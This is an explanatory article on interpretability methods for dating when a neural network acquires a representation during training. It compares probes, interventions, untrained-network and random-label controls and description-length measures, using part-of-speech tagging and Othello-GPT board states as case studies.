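# When does a neural network acquire a representation? Decodable information versus causal use during training

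## What it means to date a representation in training

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps, each of which slightly reduces the error on a batch of examples (the training loss). A language model, for instance, is trained to predict the next word of a text. During training, it learns to put plural verbs after plural subjects, although nobody programmed that rule.

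Researchers who study training often report that a network represents a feature of its input, such as whether the subject is plural or where the pieces stand on a game board, well before it can do the task that needs the feature. This may show that networks learn the concept before the skill. But the date assigned to each event depends on the measurement method and cut-off researchers choose, so the order can result from those choices as easily as from the network itself.

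### Activations, probes and interventions

For a given input, each layer of a network produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each position (in a language model, roughly at each word), and the next layer works from those vectors. Following activations through training requires checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at known steps. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit public model families that include intermediate checkpoints for making systematic study of this kind possible. One such family is Pythia, a set of language models of several sizes whose training text is also public.

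Researchers usually look for a feature in activations with a probe, a small model trained on labelled examples to predict the feature. To probe for subject number, for example, a researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the network, stores the activation at one layer and position for each, and labels each sentence singular or plural. The researcher then trains a classifier on most of the activation-label pairs and tests it on the rest. A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are learned parameters, and g converts the result into class probabilities. It can succeed only if a flat boundary in activation space separates singular from plural. A nonlinear probe adds one or more layers between h and the output, so it can also detect features that require a curved boundary. However, a probe with enough layers may compute the feature itself from other information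 in h.

A probe's high score shows only that the activations correlate with the feature. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this limitation to training the network and the probe separately. The probe trains on frozen activations after the network has trained on its own task, so the probe's score doesn't depend on how the network uses those activations.

To find out whether the network uses this information, researchers must change its activations during a run and observe the output. They commonly do this in three ways. Ablation removes a component or a feature. For example, a researcher can subtract from each activation its part along the probe's plural direction w, replacing h with h − (h·w/‖w‖²)w, and count how often the network now continues "The keys" with "is". Steering adds a direction. The researcher replaces h with h + αv while the network processes "The key", where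 v points from singular to plural and α sets the strength, and checks whether "are" becomes more likely relative to "is". An interchange intervention copies a value from another run. The researcher records the activation for "The keys", puts the part that encodes grammatical number into the run on "The key", and checks whether the verb becomes plural.

Interchange has the most developed theory of the three. A hypothesis about the computation, such as "find the subject's number, then pick the verb", predicts the output after every swap. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the prediction is correct. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the hypothesis is an exact high-level description of the network if the accuracy is 100%, and an approximate one if it is lower. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the formal treatment and extends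 the method to features spread over many units by translating the activations into new coordinates, making the swap there, and translating them back.

All of these results need careful interpretation. If ablation changes nothing, the network may carry a second copy of the feature elsewhere. If steering works, the added vector may have pushed the output along a pathway the network never uses on its own, a risk that Barez and colleagues describe. And any large enough disturbance changes the output somehow. So "causally used" has to mean that intervening on the feature moves the output as expected for that feature, and further than control changes of the same size in the same place, such as random directions.

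### Three onsets

An onset is the first checkpoint at which a measure passes a stated threshold. A feature is decodable once a probe of a stated type predicts it better than a stated baseline. The network causally uses the feature once an intervention on it passes the test just given. The network is competent once it does the task without a probe or intervention. The word "learned" is used for all three, but their onsets can differ. In the verb example, a classifier can separate singular from plural subjects at one checkpoint, swapping the number flips the verb at another, and the network writes "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" at a third.

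The dates can fall in different orders. Some decodable features have little effect on the network's predictions, as researchers have found by removing features that probes read very well. Steering may flip the verb at a checkpoint where the network still gets it wrong on its own, because later layers respond to a plural signal that earlier layers do not yet supply reliably. A network may also learn to solve the task by another route while the feature stays undecodable at the layer under study. Still, decodability tends to get the earliest date, partly for reasons that have little to do with what the network has learned.

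### Why the probe tends to come first

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) treats a probe as an estimate of mutual information. Here T is the feature (in the paper, a word's part of speech), S is the sentence, and R is the activations that the network computes from S. The mutual information I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R) is the uncertainty about T before seeing R, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. By the data-processing inequality, no function of S can hold more information about T than S does, so I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S). If every sentence yields different activations, some function maps the activations back to the sentence. Applying the same inequality to that function gives I(T;S) ≤ I(T;R), so the two quantities are equal. Under that condition, the activations of the language model BERT hold exactly as much information about parts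 of speech as the sentence does, and the same is true of any other network, trained or untrained, that gives different sentences different activations.

The argument depends on the supposition that different sentences get different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues called this mild because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors, so two sentences are vanishingly unlikely to share one. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved a version of it for decoder-only transformers, which include most current language models but not BERT. If the initial weights come from any distribution with a density, two different prompts give different activations at the last position with probability one, and this remains true after any finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps. The proof assumes smooth components,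 which rounding the weights to a coarse grid would violate, and an adversary can force a collision by giving two words identical input vectors. The same researchers found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six language models.

When the input determines a feature, as a list of moves determines the position on a chessboard, an untrained network of this kind already contains all the information about that feature. Measuring the amount of information therefore can't show when the network acquired the feature during training. Training can change only how easy the feature is to read, and Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should define and measure that ease instead.

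They also argued that one should always use the best-performing probe, however complex. A probe gives only a lower bound on the information, I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R), where H_q is the probe's own average loss, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Their conclusion follows if the goal is to measure information, but it is poor advice for dating a representation, because the better the probe, the closer it comes to decoding the feature at step 0.

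What would a definition of ease look like? Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, fix in advance a family V of predictors that the reader may use, say all linear classifiers. H_V(T|R) is the lowest expected loss that any member of V reaches when it sees R, and H_V(T|∅) is the lowest it reaches without seeing R. The usable information is the difference:

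I_V(R→T) = H_V(T|∅) − H_V(T|R)

If V, the set of functions a reader can apply, contains every possible function, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. For a smaller V, the data-processing inequality fails, and computation can create usable information. "A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints" gives the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. A network layer can similarly make information usable by a linear probe. A probe's curve over training therefore shows when that probe can use the information, and a different probe may give a different onset.

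*Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) tested eight pretrained language models on two features of geometric constraints. For one feature, a linear classifier on the raw input parameters scored 0.372, where guessing gives 0.125. A more flexible, tree-based classifier on the same parameters reached about 0.70, and linear probes on the models' activations reached 0.678 to 0.720. The input already contained the information, and pretraining made it linearly decodable. For the other feature, networks with random weights already scored 0.676 to 0.690, compared with 0.718 to 0.739 after pretraining, so a probe's score means little without the same probe's score on an untrained network.

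A probe also has the advantage of training on labels that mark which subjects are plural, whereas the network has to learn its own readout from the training loss alone. The readout is the final matrix that turns the last activation into a score for every word in the vocabulary. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies how it develops. The score of a word is h·w, where h is the last activation and w is the word's row in the readout, so the choice between "are" and "is" depends on the sign of h·(w_are − w_is). Early in training, w_are − w_is may point in a very different direction from the one along which h separates plural from singular.

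In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, a linear probe for subject number had nearly reached its maximum accuracy by training step 512 of 143,000, while the network's own choice of verb was still at chance. Readouts from other intermediate checkpoints, applied to the same activations, did no better than the network's own. Probes on the words of the prompt alone stayed near chance, so surface vocabulary does not explain the linear probe's accuracy.

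He and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned, using a simpler target, the frequency class of the next word. Slower readouts produced a wider early gap between probe and output. The gap closed by step 2,048 in the slowest run and by step 1,024 in the others, and all the runs ended at nearly the same loss. With one run per setting and only 31 million parameters, this is weak evidence about large models, but it suggests that the length of a lead can depend on a single training setting.

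The last reason is logical. A network can't use a feature through a given layer unless that layer's activations vary with the feature, because later layers would otherwise have nothing to respond to. At the final layer, the network's choice between two fixed words is a linear rule on h, and a linear probe uses labels to search for the best such rule. Given enough examples, the probe is unlikely to score below the network. We would therefore expect the feature to become decodable before the network uses it, or at the same checkpoint, even if there were nothing to discover about the network.

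### How a threshold makes a lead

Take an invented example, with a probe for some feature and a task that needs it.

| Training step | Probe accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 5% |
| 4,000 | 92% | 40% |
| 8,000 | 97% | 90% |

If a researcher counts the feature as decodable at 70% probe accuracy and the network as competent at 50% task accuracy, the probe passes its threshold at step 0 and the network passes at step 8,000. This gives the representation an apparent lead of 8,000 steps. But at step 0 the weights are random, so the probe's 74% accuracy there is only the baseline for an untrained network. A fairer threshold is halfway between that baseline and 100%, which is 87%. The probe first passes it at step 4,000, reducing the lead to 4,000 steps. Lowering the competence threshold from 50% to 40%, which is about as defensible, moves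 the start of competence to step 4,000 as well and eliminates the lead.

Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, used a halfway rule to date the acquisition of 611 words in four models. They measured surprisal, which is high when the model gives a word low probability where it occurs, and counted a word as learned once its surprisal had fallen halfway from the chance level to the lowest level the model reached. The rule follows child-language research, which dates a word to the age at which half of children produce it. In the invented example, a similar rule sets the threshold at 85.5%, halfway between the untrained baseline and the best score reached, and the date is again 4,000.

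He and colleagues used a looser rule to date word categories in Pythia's readout. The score had to be at least 55%, and at least five points above its value at initialisation, for three checkpoints in a row. Applying that rule here sets the threshold at 79% and moves the onset to step 2,000.

None of these rules is the correct one. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) averages the date over cut-offs from 0.50 to 0.95, so that the result doesn't depend on a single cut-off. One could also report the order under each rule and check whether it changes. Researchers should choose a rule before looking at the curves because, as Xun warns in *Lagged Coupling* (2026), thresholds tuned afterwards can make noise look like emergence.

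The spacing of the checkpoints matters as well. The probe passed 87% somewhere between steps 2,000 and 4,000, and the network passed 50% somewhere between 4,000 and 8,000, so the true lead could be anything from almost nothing to almost 6,000 steps. (Chang and Bergen used about 200 checkpoints, most densely early in training, and fitted a smooth curve through them.)

The task score can also exaggerate the gap between probe and task accuracy. If the task requires ten correct moves and errors are independent, task accuracies of 5, 40 and 90% correspond to about 74, 91 and 99% on a single move, which is close to the probe's 80, 92 and 97%. Barez and colleagues describe a wider dispute over whether the sudden abilities of language models are artefacts of all-or-nothing scores like this one. Some are, but sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures.

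### What a claim of precedence has to show

Showing that a representation precedes competence therefore takes more than two dates. At a checkpoint before competence, a probe of a stated type must beat the same probe on the untrained network by a margin fixed in advance. It must also beat the same probe on the raw input wherever the words alone might reveal the feature. At that same checkpoint, and not just in the finished network, changing the representation must change the output as the feature predicts, by more than matched control changes do and by more than the same intervention does in an untrained network. Competence must still be low at that checkpoint on both a graded score and an all-or-nothing one. The order must also hold under other reasonable thresholds and after allowing for the gaps between checkpoints. Without the intervention, the evidence shows only that the feature could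 be decoded before the network was competent, which one should expect anyway.

Researchers can test for causal use of a feature before the network is competent. An intervention can measurably shift the odds of "are" against "is" while "is" remains more likely. An intervention can also supply a strong, clean signal that the network cannot yet compute from an ordinary sentence. In either case, the later layers already respond to the feature, and the researcher can look for what is still missing.

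## Part-of-speech tagging: untrained networks and random labels as controls

Part-of-speech tagging labels each word of a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. Most words nearly always carry the same tag, so a probe can score well with very little help from the network. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that giving each word its most frequent tag, whatever the sentence, correctly tags 89.9% of the words in English newspaper text. A trained network can improve on this baseline by only about ten percentage points, and a network with random weights already achieves part of that improvement.

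### Reading tags from random weights

To compare training tasks, Zhang and Bowman trained LSTMs (recurrent networks, which read a sentence word by word and update a memory at each step) on language modelling, translation, reproducing the input sentence and generating neighbouring sentences. They left another LSTM untrained, with random weights between −0.1 and 0.1. They then froze each network and trained a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to predict which of 45 part-of-speech tags a word had from the network's activation at that word. The tagged sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of annotated English.

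The table gives the probe's accuracy (%) on the first layer. The trained language model had seen 63 million sentences.

| Probe training data | Most frequent tag of each word | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

When the probe is trained on all of its data, the trained network scores three points higher than the untrained one. When the probe is trained on 1% of the data, about 400 sentences, the gap is 20 points, and the untrained network does worse than the plain word lookup. The size of the probe's training set doesn't affect what the network learned, but it determines whether random weights look nearly as good as trained ones or far worse.

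Zhang and Bowman also tried a harder scheme, CCG supertags, which describe how a word combines with the words around it. There are 1,327 of them, and context matters more. The word lookup scored 71.6%, the untrained LSTM 85.4% and the language model 93.0%. The untrained LSTM thus achieved nearly two thirds of the language model's improvement over the lookup, so its random weights must also pass on some information about the surrounding words.

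Training can also make tags harder to decode. Probes on LSTMs trained to reproduce five million input sentences scored about 92% on parts of speech, below the 93.7% for the untrained network. Probe accuracy may therefore fall below its starting value during training.

### Why random weights keep the words

An untrained LSTM first converts each word to a random vector. "Book" gets the same vector every time, and two random vectors with 500 entries are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a probe can tell the words apart and learn a tag for each. Zhang and Bowman's probe scored 90.2% on these vectors alone, about the same as the lookup baseline.

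The recurrent layer then mixes in the context. An LSTM updates its memory c at word t by the rule

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t

where g_t depends on the current word and the previous output, and the gates f_t and i_t lie between 0 and 1. With small random weights and no bias terms, both gates stay close to one half. Each step therefore keeps about half of the old memory and adds a contribution from the new word. A word's direct trace halves with every further step, but it remains readable for several. Another LSTM reads the sentence from right to left, so the activation also holds traces of the words that follow.

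Those traces are enough to resolve many ambiguous cases. "Book" is a verb in "to book a room" and a noun in "a book", and the word before it distinguishes the two uses. A probe can memorise such combinations if it is trained on enough examples, but 400 sentences contain very few of them.

Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from an activation. The untrained LSTM beat every trained network. If tagging needed only the neighbouring words, the untrained LSTM should have won at tagging too, but it lost. The trained language model must therefore carry information about syntactic categories that the probe would otherwise have to memorise. Engineers had long used random networks' ability to retain information about their inputs. In reservoir computing, they leave a random recurrent network fixed and train only a readout on top, for tasks such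 as speech recognition.

### A task that only the probe can learn

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, kept the trained network and randomised the labels instead. For their control task, they gave each distinct word in the corpus one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely so that the proportions resembled the real ones. Every occurrence of a word got the same tag. They then trained a probe of the same design on the same activations to predict these random tags, and tested it on held-out sentences.

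Here is an invented example with two sentences.

| Sentence | Word | Real tag | Random tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs run | dogs | noun | adjective |
| Dogs run | run | verb | determiner |
| The run ended | the | determiner | noun |
| The run ended | run | noun | determiner |
| The run ended | ended | verb | noun |

The researcher assigns "run" a random tag, such as determiner, and keeps it the same in every sentence, whereas the word's real tag depends on the sentence. The network cannot have learned this arbitrary tag, so the probe can get it right only by recognising the word in the activation and remembering its label.

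Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random tags. If two probes both get 96% of real tags right, but the first gets 92% of random tags right and the second gets 60%, their selectivities are 4 and 36 points. The first probe can memorise almost any labelling of individual words, so its 96% on real tags is weak evidence that the activations group words by part of speech.

Hewitt and Liang ran the test on the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model with two bidirectional LSTM layers.

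| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer improves accuracy on real tags by 0.1 percentage points and on random tags by more than 21. Dropout, which switches off random units while the probe trains, was the usual way to restrain large probes, but it left selectivity at 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units gave much higher selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy on real tags.

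The probes also made different mistakes. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the large probe tended to label "Systems", which the corpus tags as a singular proper noun, as a plural one. The linear probe did so less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the large probe picked up two signals, one for plural endings and one for proper names, and combined them into its own category.

### Which layer represents parts of speech?

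Earlier studies had found slightly better tagging from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and had read this as a fact about where the model stores parts of speech. Selectivity reverses the order. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe gave these results, including a baseline in which an untrained LSTM layer runs on top of ELMo's trained word vectors:

| Activations | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
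|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

On real tags, layer 2 hardly beats the untrained LSTM, but training may still have added part-of-speech information to it. Random tags are ten points harder to learn from layer 2, so a probe there has less access to word identity and must get the real tags from something else. This is a good reason not to rank layers by accuracy, but a weaker reason to say that layer 2 represents parts of speech better, since nearly all the difference in selectivity between the two ELMo layers comes from the random tags.

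### What each control catches

An untrained baseline accounts for what the input and the architecture supply, while a control task measures how much the probe could have memorised. A probe can pass one check and fail the other. For example, if a probe has to say whether a word comes first in its sentence, an untrained network that receives position numbers as input would already contain the answer. Only the untrained baseline would reveal this. Selectivity would look fine, because position numbers don't make random tags assigned by word type easier to learn. Conversely, training might make individual words easier to recognise without sorting them into nouns and verbs. The probe would then beat the untrained baseline by memorising each word's tag, which the control task would reveal.

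Neither control changes an activation, so neither can show that the network uses the tags. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a case where probes failed the control task but an intervention worked. It studies function vectors, steering directions that make a language model perform a task. For the task of naming an object's colour, a probe with a hidden layer put the right answer among its top ten guesses 82% of the time in a base Llama model, but it reached 88% with control labels. This result therefore failed the control, as did the corresponding results in five other models. A probe can do well on this task by learning which colours are common, because there are only about eight to choose from. Yet adding the function vector steered most of the models into the task, with success rates between 48% and 90%. Researchers have since adapted control tasks to interventions, in work on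 grammar in the Pythia models.

### When the two controls disagree

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a probe that one control ranks best and the other worst. It has no separate classifier. They place 200 trainable vectors in front of the sentence, add the word to tag at the end, and have the language model GPT-2 itself produce a symbol for the tag. They compared this with a linear probe and a probe with hidden layers (accuracy in %):

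| Probe | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 13.1 | 74.5 | 19.8 |
| Hidden layers | 94.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 24.4 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 38.8 | 48.8 | 40.8 |

Always guessing the most common tag scores 12.6%, so prompting extracts almost nothing from random weights. Prompting is the best of the three methods by that standard but the worst by selectivity.

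Li and colleagues traced the conflict to the control task's assumption that activations contain no information about the random tags, so that accuracy on those tags measures only the probe. Each random tag depends on the word, and the activations contain information about the word. When Li and colleagues ran the control task on untrained GPT-2, accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7% for prompting and from 48.8% to 35.8% for the linear probe. Accuracy on random tags therefore reflects both the probe's capacity and how easily it can recognise words in those activations.

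The objection is sound, and Hewitt and Liang rely on the same point when they compare layers, since they hold the probe fixed and attribute the change in selectivity to word identity. Selectivity is still useful for comparing how well a probe reads tags with how well it reads words. But it doesn't measure the probe alone, so it shouldn't be the only criterion for choosing one.

The results also depend on the kind of untrained network. Random tags were easier to learn from Hewitt and Liang's untrained LSTM than from ELMo, but harder to learn from untrained GPT-2 than from trained GPT-2. This is probably because Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors underneath, while Li and colleagues reset everything. The scores on real tags differ even more, with 93.7% for Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM and at best 47.9% for untrained GPT-2. The two studies use different architectures and probes,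 so a baseline from one cannot be used in the other. A study of another task, such as reading an Othello board from a network that predicts moves, needs its own untrained network.

Random labels also have to match the shortcut a probe could use. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes on activations from a model's written-out reasoning to predict whether copying an activation into a run without reasoning would produce the right answer. Copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. They therefore gave each position one random label, and in another version shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the real probes for Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.84, against 0.62 and 0.55 for the two controls.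 For numerical targets, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, shuffled the target values and reported what share of the resulting error the real probe removes.

On some tasks, memorising words would not help a probe at all. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) omits control tasks from its study of character counting on the grounds that a probe given only the token's identity would have no basis for an answer. This addresses memorisation, but not how much a probe could decode from an untrained network.

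### Counting bits instead of errors

Both controls also rely on accuracy, which can be similar for very different activations when it is near the ceiling. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring how much effort it takes to learn the tags. Suppose Alice has the activations and the tags, Bob has only the activations, and Alice must send him the tags in as few bits as possible. If a probe assigns probability p to the correct tag, sending that tag takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and about 0.15 bits at p = 0.9.

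Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the cost has to cover that too. In the online version of the method, Alice sends a first small block of t₁ tags at a flat rate of log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible tags. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses it to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue, with blocks that roughly double in size, until she has sent all the tags. The total is

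L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(Yᵢ₊₁ | Hᵢ₊₁)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, and Yᵢ₊₁ and Hᵢ₊₁ are the tags and activations of the next block. A probe that learns from few examples yields a short code, even if another catches up with it in the end. The measure thus includes the effect that Zhang and Bowman got by cutting the training data.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on ELMo with a probe that has two hidden layers. Sending all the tags using the same number of bits for each would take about 5,100 kilobits.

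| Activations | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Code length, real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Layer 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take far more bits to encode. Code length was also stable across ten probe designs, whereas accuracy on the word vectors was higher for random tags in eight of them. A second version of the method directly includes the probe's weights in the code length and prunes unneeded units. On layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, and to 272 and 260 for random ones.

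Real tags have the shorter code on layer 1, so code length ranks the layers in the opposite order to selectivity. Code length measures how easily the tags can be learned from a layer by any means, including word identity, while selectivity is lower when a layer makes words easy to recognise.

Code length should still be compared with an untrained baseline. In a separate experiment on a larger corpus, Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's layers with random ones and kept the trained word vectors. Accuracy was 95.7% with the random first layer and 97.8% with the trained one. The difference in code length was much clearer, at 294 kilobits with the random layer and 192 with the trained one. The word vectors alone needed 462 kilobits, so the random layer saved 168, more than half of the 270 that the trained layer saved. Voita and Titov report that the random network gains less than half as much from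 context as the trained network. This is true of compression ratios but, for this task, not of bits.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers also use newer tools to look for features without labels. One is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. The unit that controls one direction is called a latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one feature. To check this at scale, they have a language model describe the texts on which a latent is active, then test whether a model can use the description to pick out the words that activate it. Hewitt and Liang's control task doesn't apply here because there are no labels to randomise, but an untrained network can still serve as a baseline.

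In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies. One copy was Pythia's checkpoint from step 0. For others, they redrew each weight matrix with the same mean and variance as the trained one, and either kept the trained word vectors or redrew them too. The description scores for trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the gap was wider in small models. Scores fell to near chance only when every occurrence of a word got a new random vector.

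That last condition suggests the same cause as in the LSTMs. As long as a word keeps its vector, random layers pass its identity along, and an autoencoder can find it. One latent in the step-0 network responded to the word "trainers", and a latent like that is easy to describe correctly. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different words. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained networks but stayed narrow in random ones. They conclude that a high average score does not prove that autoencoders have learned something from trained networks, but they do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing from them.

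Other methods also pass the untrained-network control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in single dimensions of the activations. It reports average scores of 0.76 to 0.84 in three trained models and 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights, where 0.5 is chance. None of 175 candidate features reached the threshold for discovery in two of the untrained models, but 11 did in the third.

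Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. In their main comparison, the partly random autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts, such as changing the country of Paris while leaving its language alone. The best matches come mostly from a version whose directions can move as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stays at 0.8 or above. This restriction is loose, because a direction of length 1 that keeps 0.8 of its random start can still learn a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction.

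A stricter baseline freezes the directions completely. The fact-editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, from 0.72 or more for the fully trained autoencoder, but in one comparison the single-latent probing score stayed at 0.70. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will track almost any concept by chance.

*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) includes a similar check on its own finding. Fine-tuning on example answers changed a model's activations by 15.9 standard deviations of run-to-run noise when measured with a trained autoencoder, and by 16.4 with a random one. The change is real, but it gives no evidence about the trained autoencoder's features.

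### Controls at every checkpoint

Most of these experiments compare a trained network with a random one, but finding out when a network acquires a representation requires measurements throughout training. In one of the first attempts, *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (2018), Saphra and Lopez tracked how a language model represents part of speech during training. According to *Understanding Domain Learning in Language Models Through Subpopulation Analysis* (2022), their probes' scores stayed stable while the language model improved immensely. Saphra and Lopez got clearer patterns by comparing the model's activations with those of a separately trained tagger, using shuffled tags as a control, and concluded that the model learns part of speech early.

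Running the control task once, on the final network, is not enough. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracks selectivity through training and finds that scores on control labels barely change, so for many features the selectivity curve is just the probe's own curve shifted down. But Li and colleagues' linear probe gained 13 points on random tags between untrained and trained GPT-2, so one can't count on this. Take an invented run in which the random tags do move:

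| Training step | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94 | 90 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 78 | 16 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 76 | 21 |

A halfway rule puts the onset at step 1,000 when applied to selectivity, but at step 8,000 when applied to accuracy on the real tags. At step 1,000, the probe predicts real tags no better than at the start. Selectivity has risen only because words have become harder to recognise, which lowers accuracy on the random labels. Researchers should publish both accuracy curves, not just the difference.

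A fixed cut-off on selectivity can fail. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reports negative selectivity for the length and depth of grammatical links, because word identity is easier to decode than the real labels. But selectivity for both features rises steadily during training, so a rule that requires a positive value could miss a feature that the network is plainly acquiring. Selectivity can also be inflated when the test set contains only word sequences that are absent from the probe's training data. The control probe then can't rely on memorization, so its score drops below zero on the measure used for such tasks and selectivity exceeds the real score.

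At each checkpoint, the researcher trains two new probes, one on the real tags and one on random tags, keeping the probe design and the amount of data fixed. Each set of random tags should stay the same across checkpoints, or chance differences between sets will look like changes in the network. Repeating the test with several sets shows how large those differences are. The untrained baseline includes the network at step 0 of the run and a few other random initialisations. Because weights change in scale during training, the researcher can also build a baseline for each checkpoint by redrawing the weights at random with that checkpoint's mean and variance, as Heap and colleagues did for finished models.

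Researchers should also choose the amount of probe data in advance. With Zhang and Bowman's full training set, probe accuracy for their language model would rise only three points during training, from 93.7% to 96.7%, so half a point of noise could shift the measured onset by several checkpoints. With 1% of the data, accuracy would rise 20 points, and the same noise would matter much less.

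## Othello: a board state read from a move predictor

In part-of-speech tagging, most words can be tagged correctly from the word alone. A board game is a harder test because the position has to be worked out from the list of moves. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses Othello, in which black and white take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if the new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc may change colour many times in a game, often because of a move several tiles away.

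### A network that sees only moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and treated each game as a sentence. The vocabulary has 60 words, one for each tile except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start. They trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and activations of 512 numbers, to predict the next move from the moves so far. It was not given the board or the rules.

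Before training, the network's top choice was illegal 93.29% of the time, and afterwards 0.01%. Memorised games can't explain this. Othello has only four possible opening moves, and when the researchers removed every game with one particular opening from the training data, the error rate was still only 0.02%. Another copy trained on part of a set of about 140,000 championship games between people made illegal choices 5.17% of the time.

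They then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. The table gives the percentage of tiles the probes misclassified after each layer, for the network trained on random games and for an untrained one.

| Layer | Linear probe, untrained | Linear probe, trained | Probe with one hidden layer, untrained | Probe with one hidden layer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 25.5 | 11.3 |
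| 2 | 27.1 | 20.5 | 25.4 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 20.4 | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 28.0 | 20.6 | 25.8 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 28.3 | 21.1 | 26.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 28.5 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 28.7 | 22.2 | 26.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 26.4 | 4.6 |

Training the network cuts the nonlinear probe's error rate from about 26% to 1.7% at the best layer. The linear probe's error rate falls by only five to eight points and never drops below 20%. Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

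### Why random weights get three quarters of the board right

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong for 53% of tiles, since the board holds an average of 34 discs during a game. (A footnote in *Emergent World Representations* gives the error as 47%, but that is the share of tiles guessed correctly.) The untrained network does much better because, as with tagging, random weights preserve information about which words occurred. Discs never leave the board in Othello, so a tile is occupied if its word has appeared in the list of moves. A probe that identified every occupied tile but guessed the colours at random would be wrong on half the occupied tiles, or about 26.5% of the board. The untrained network's error rates are all within 2.5 percentage points of that figure.

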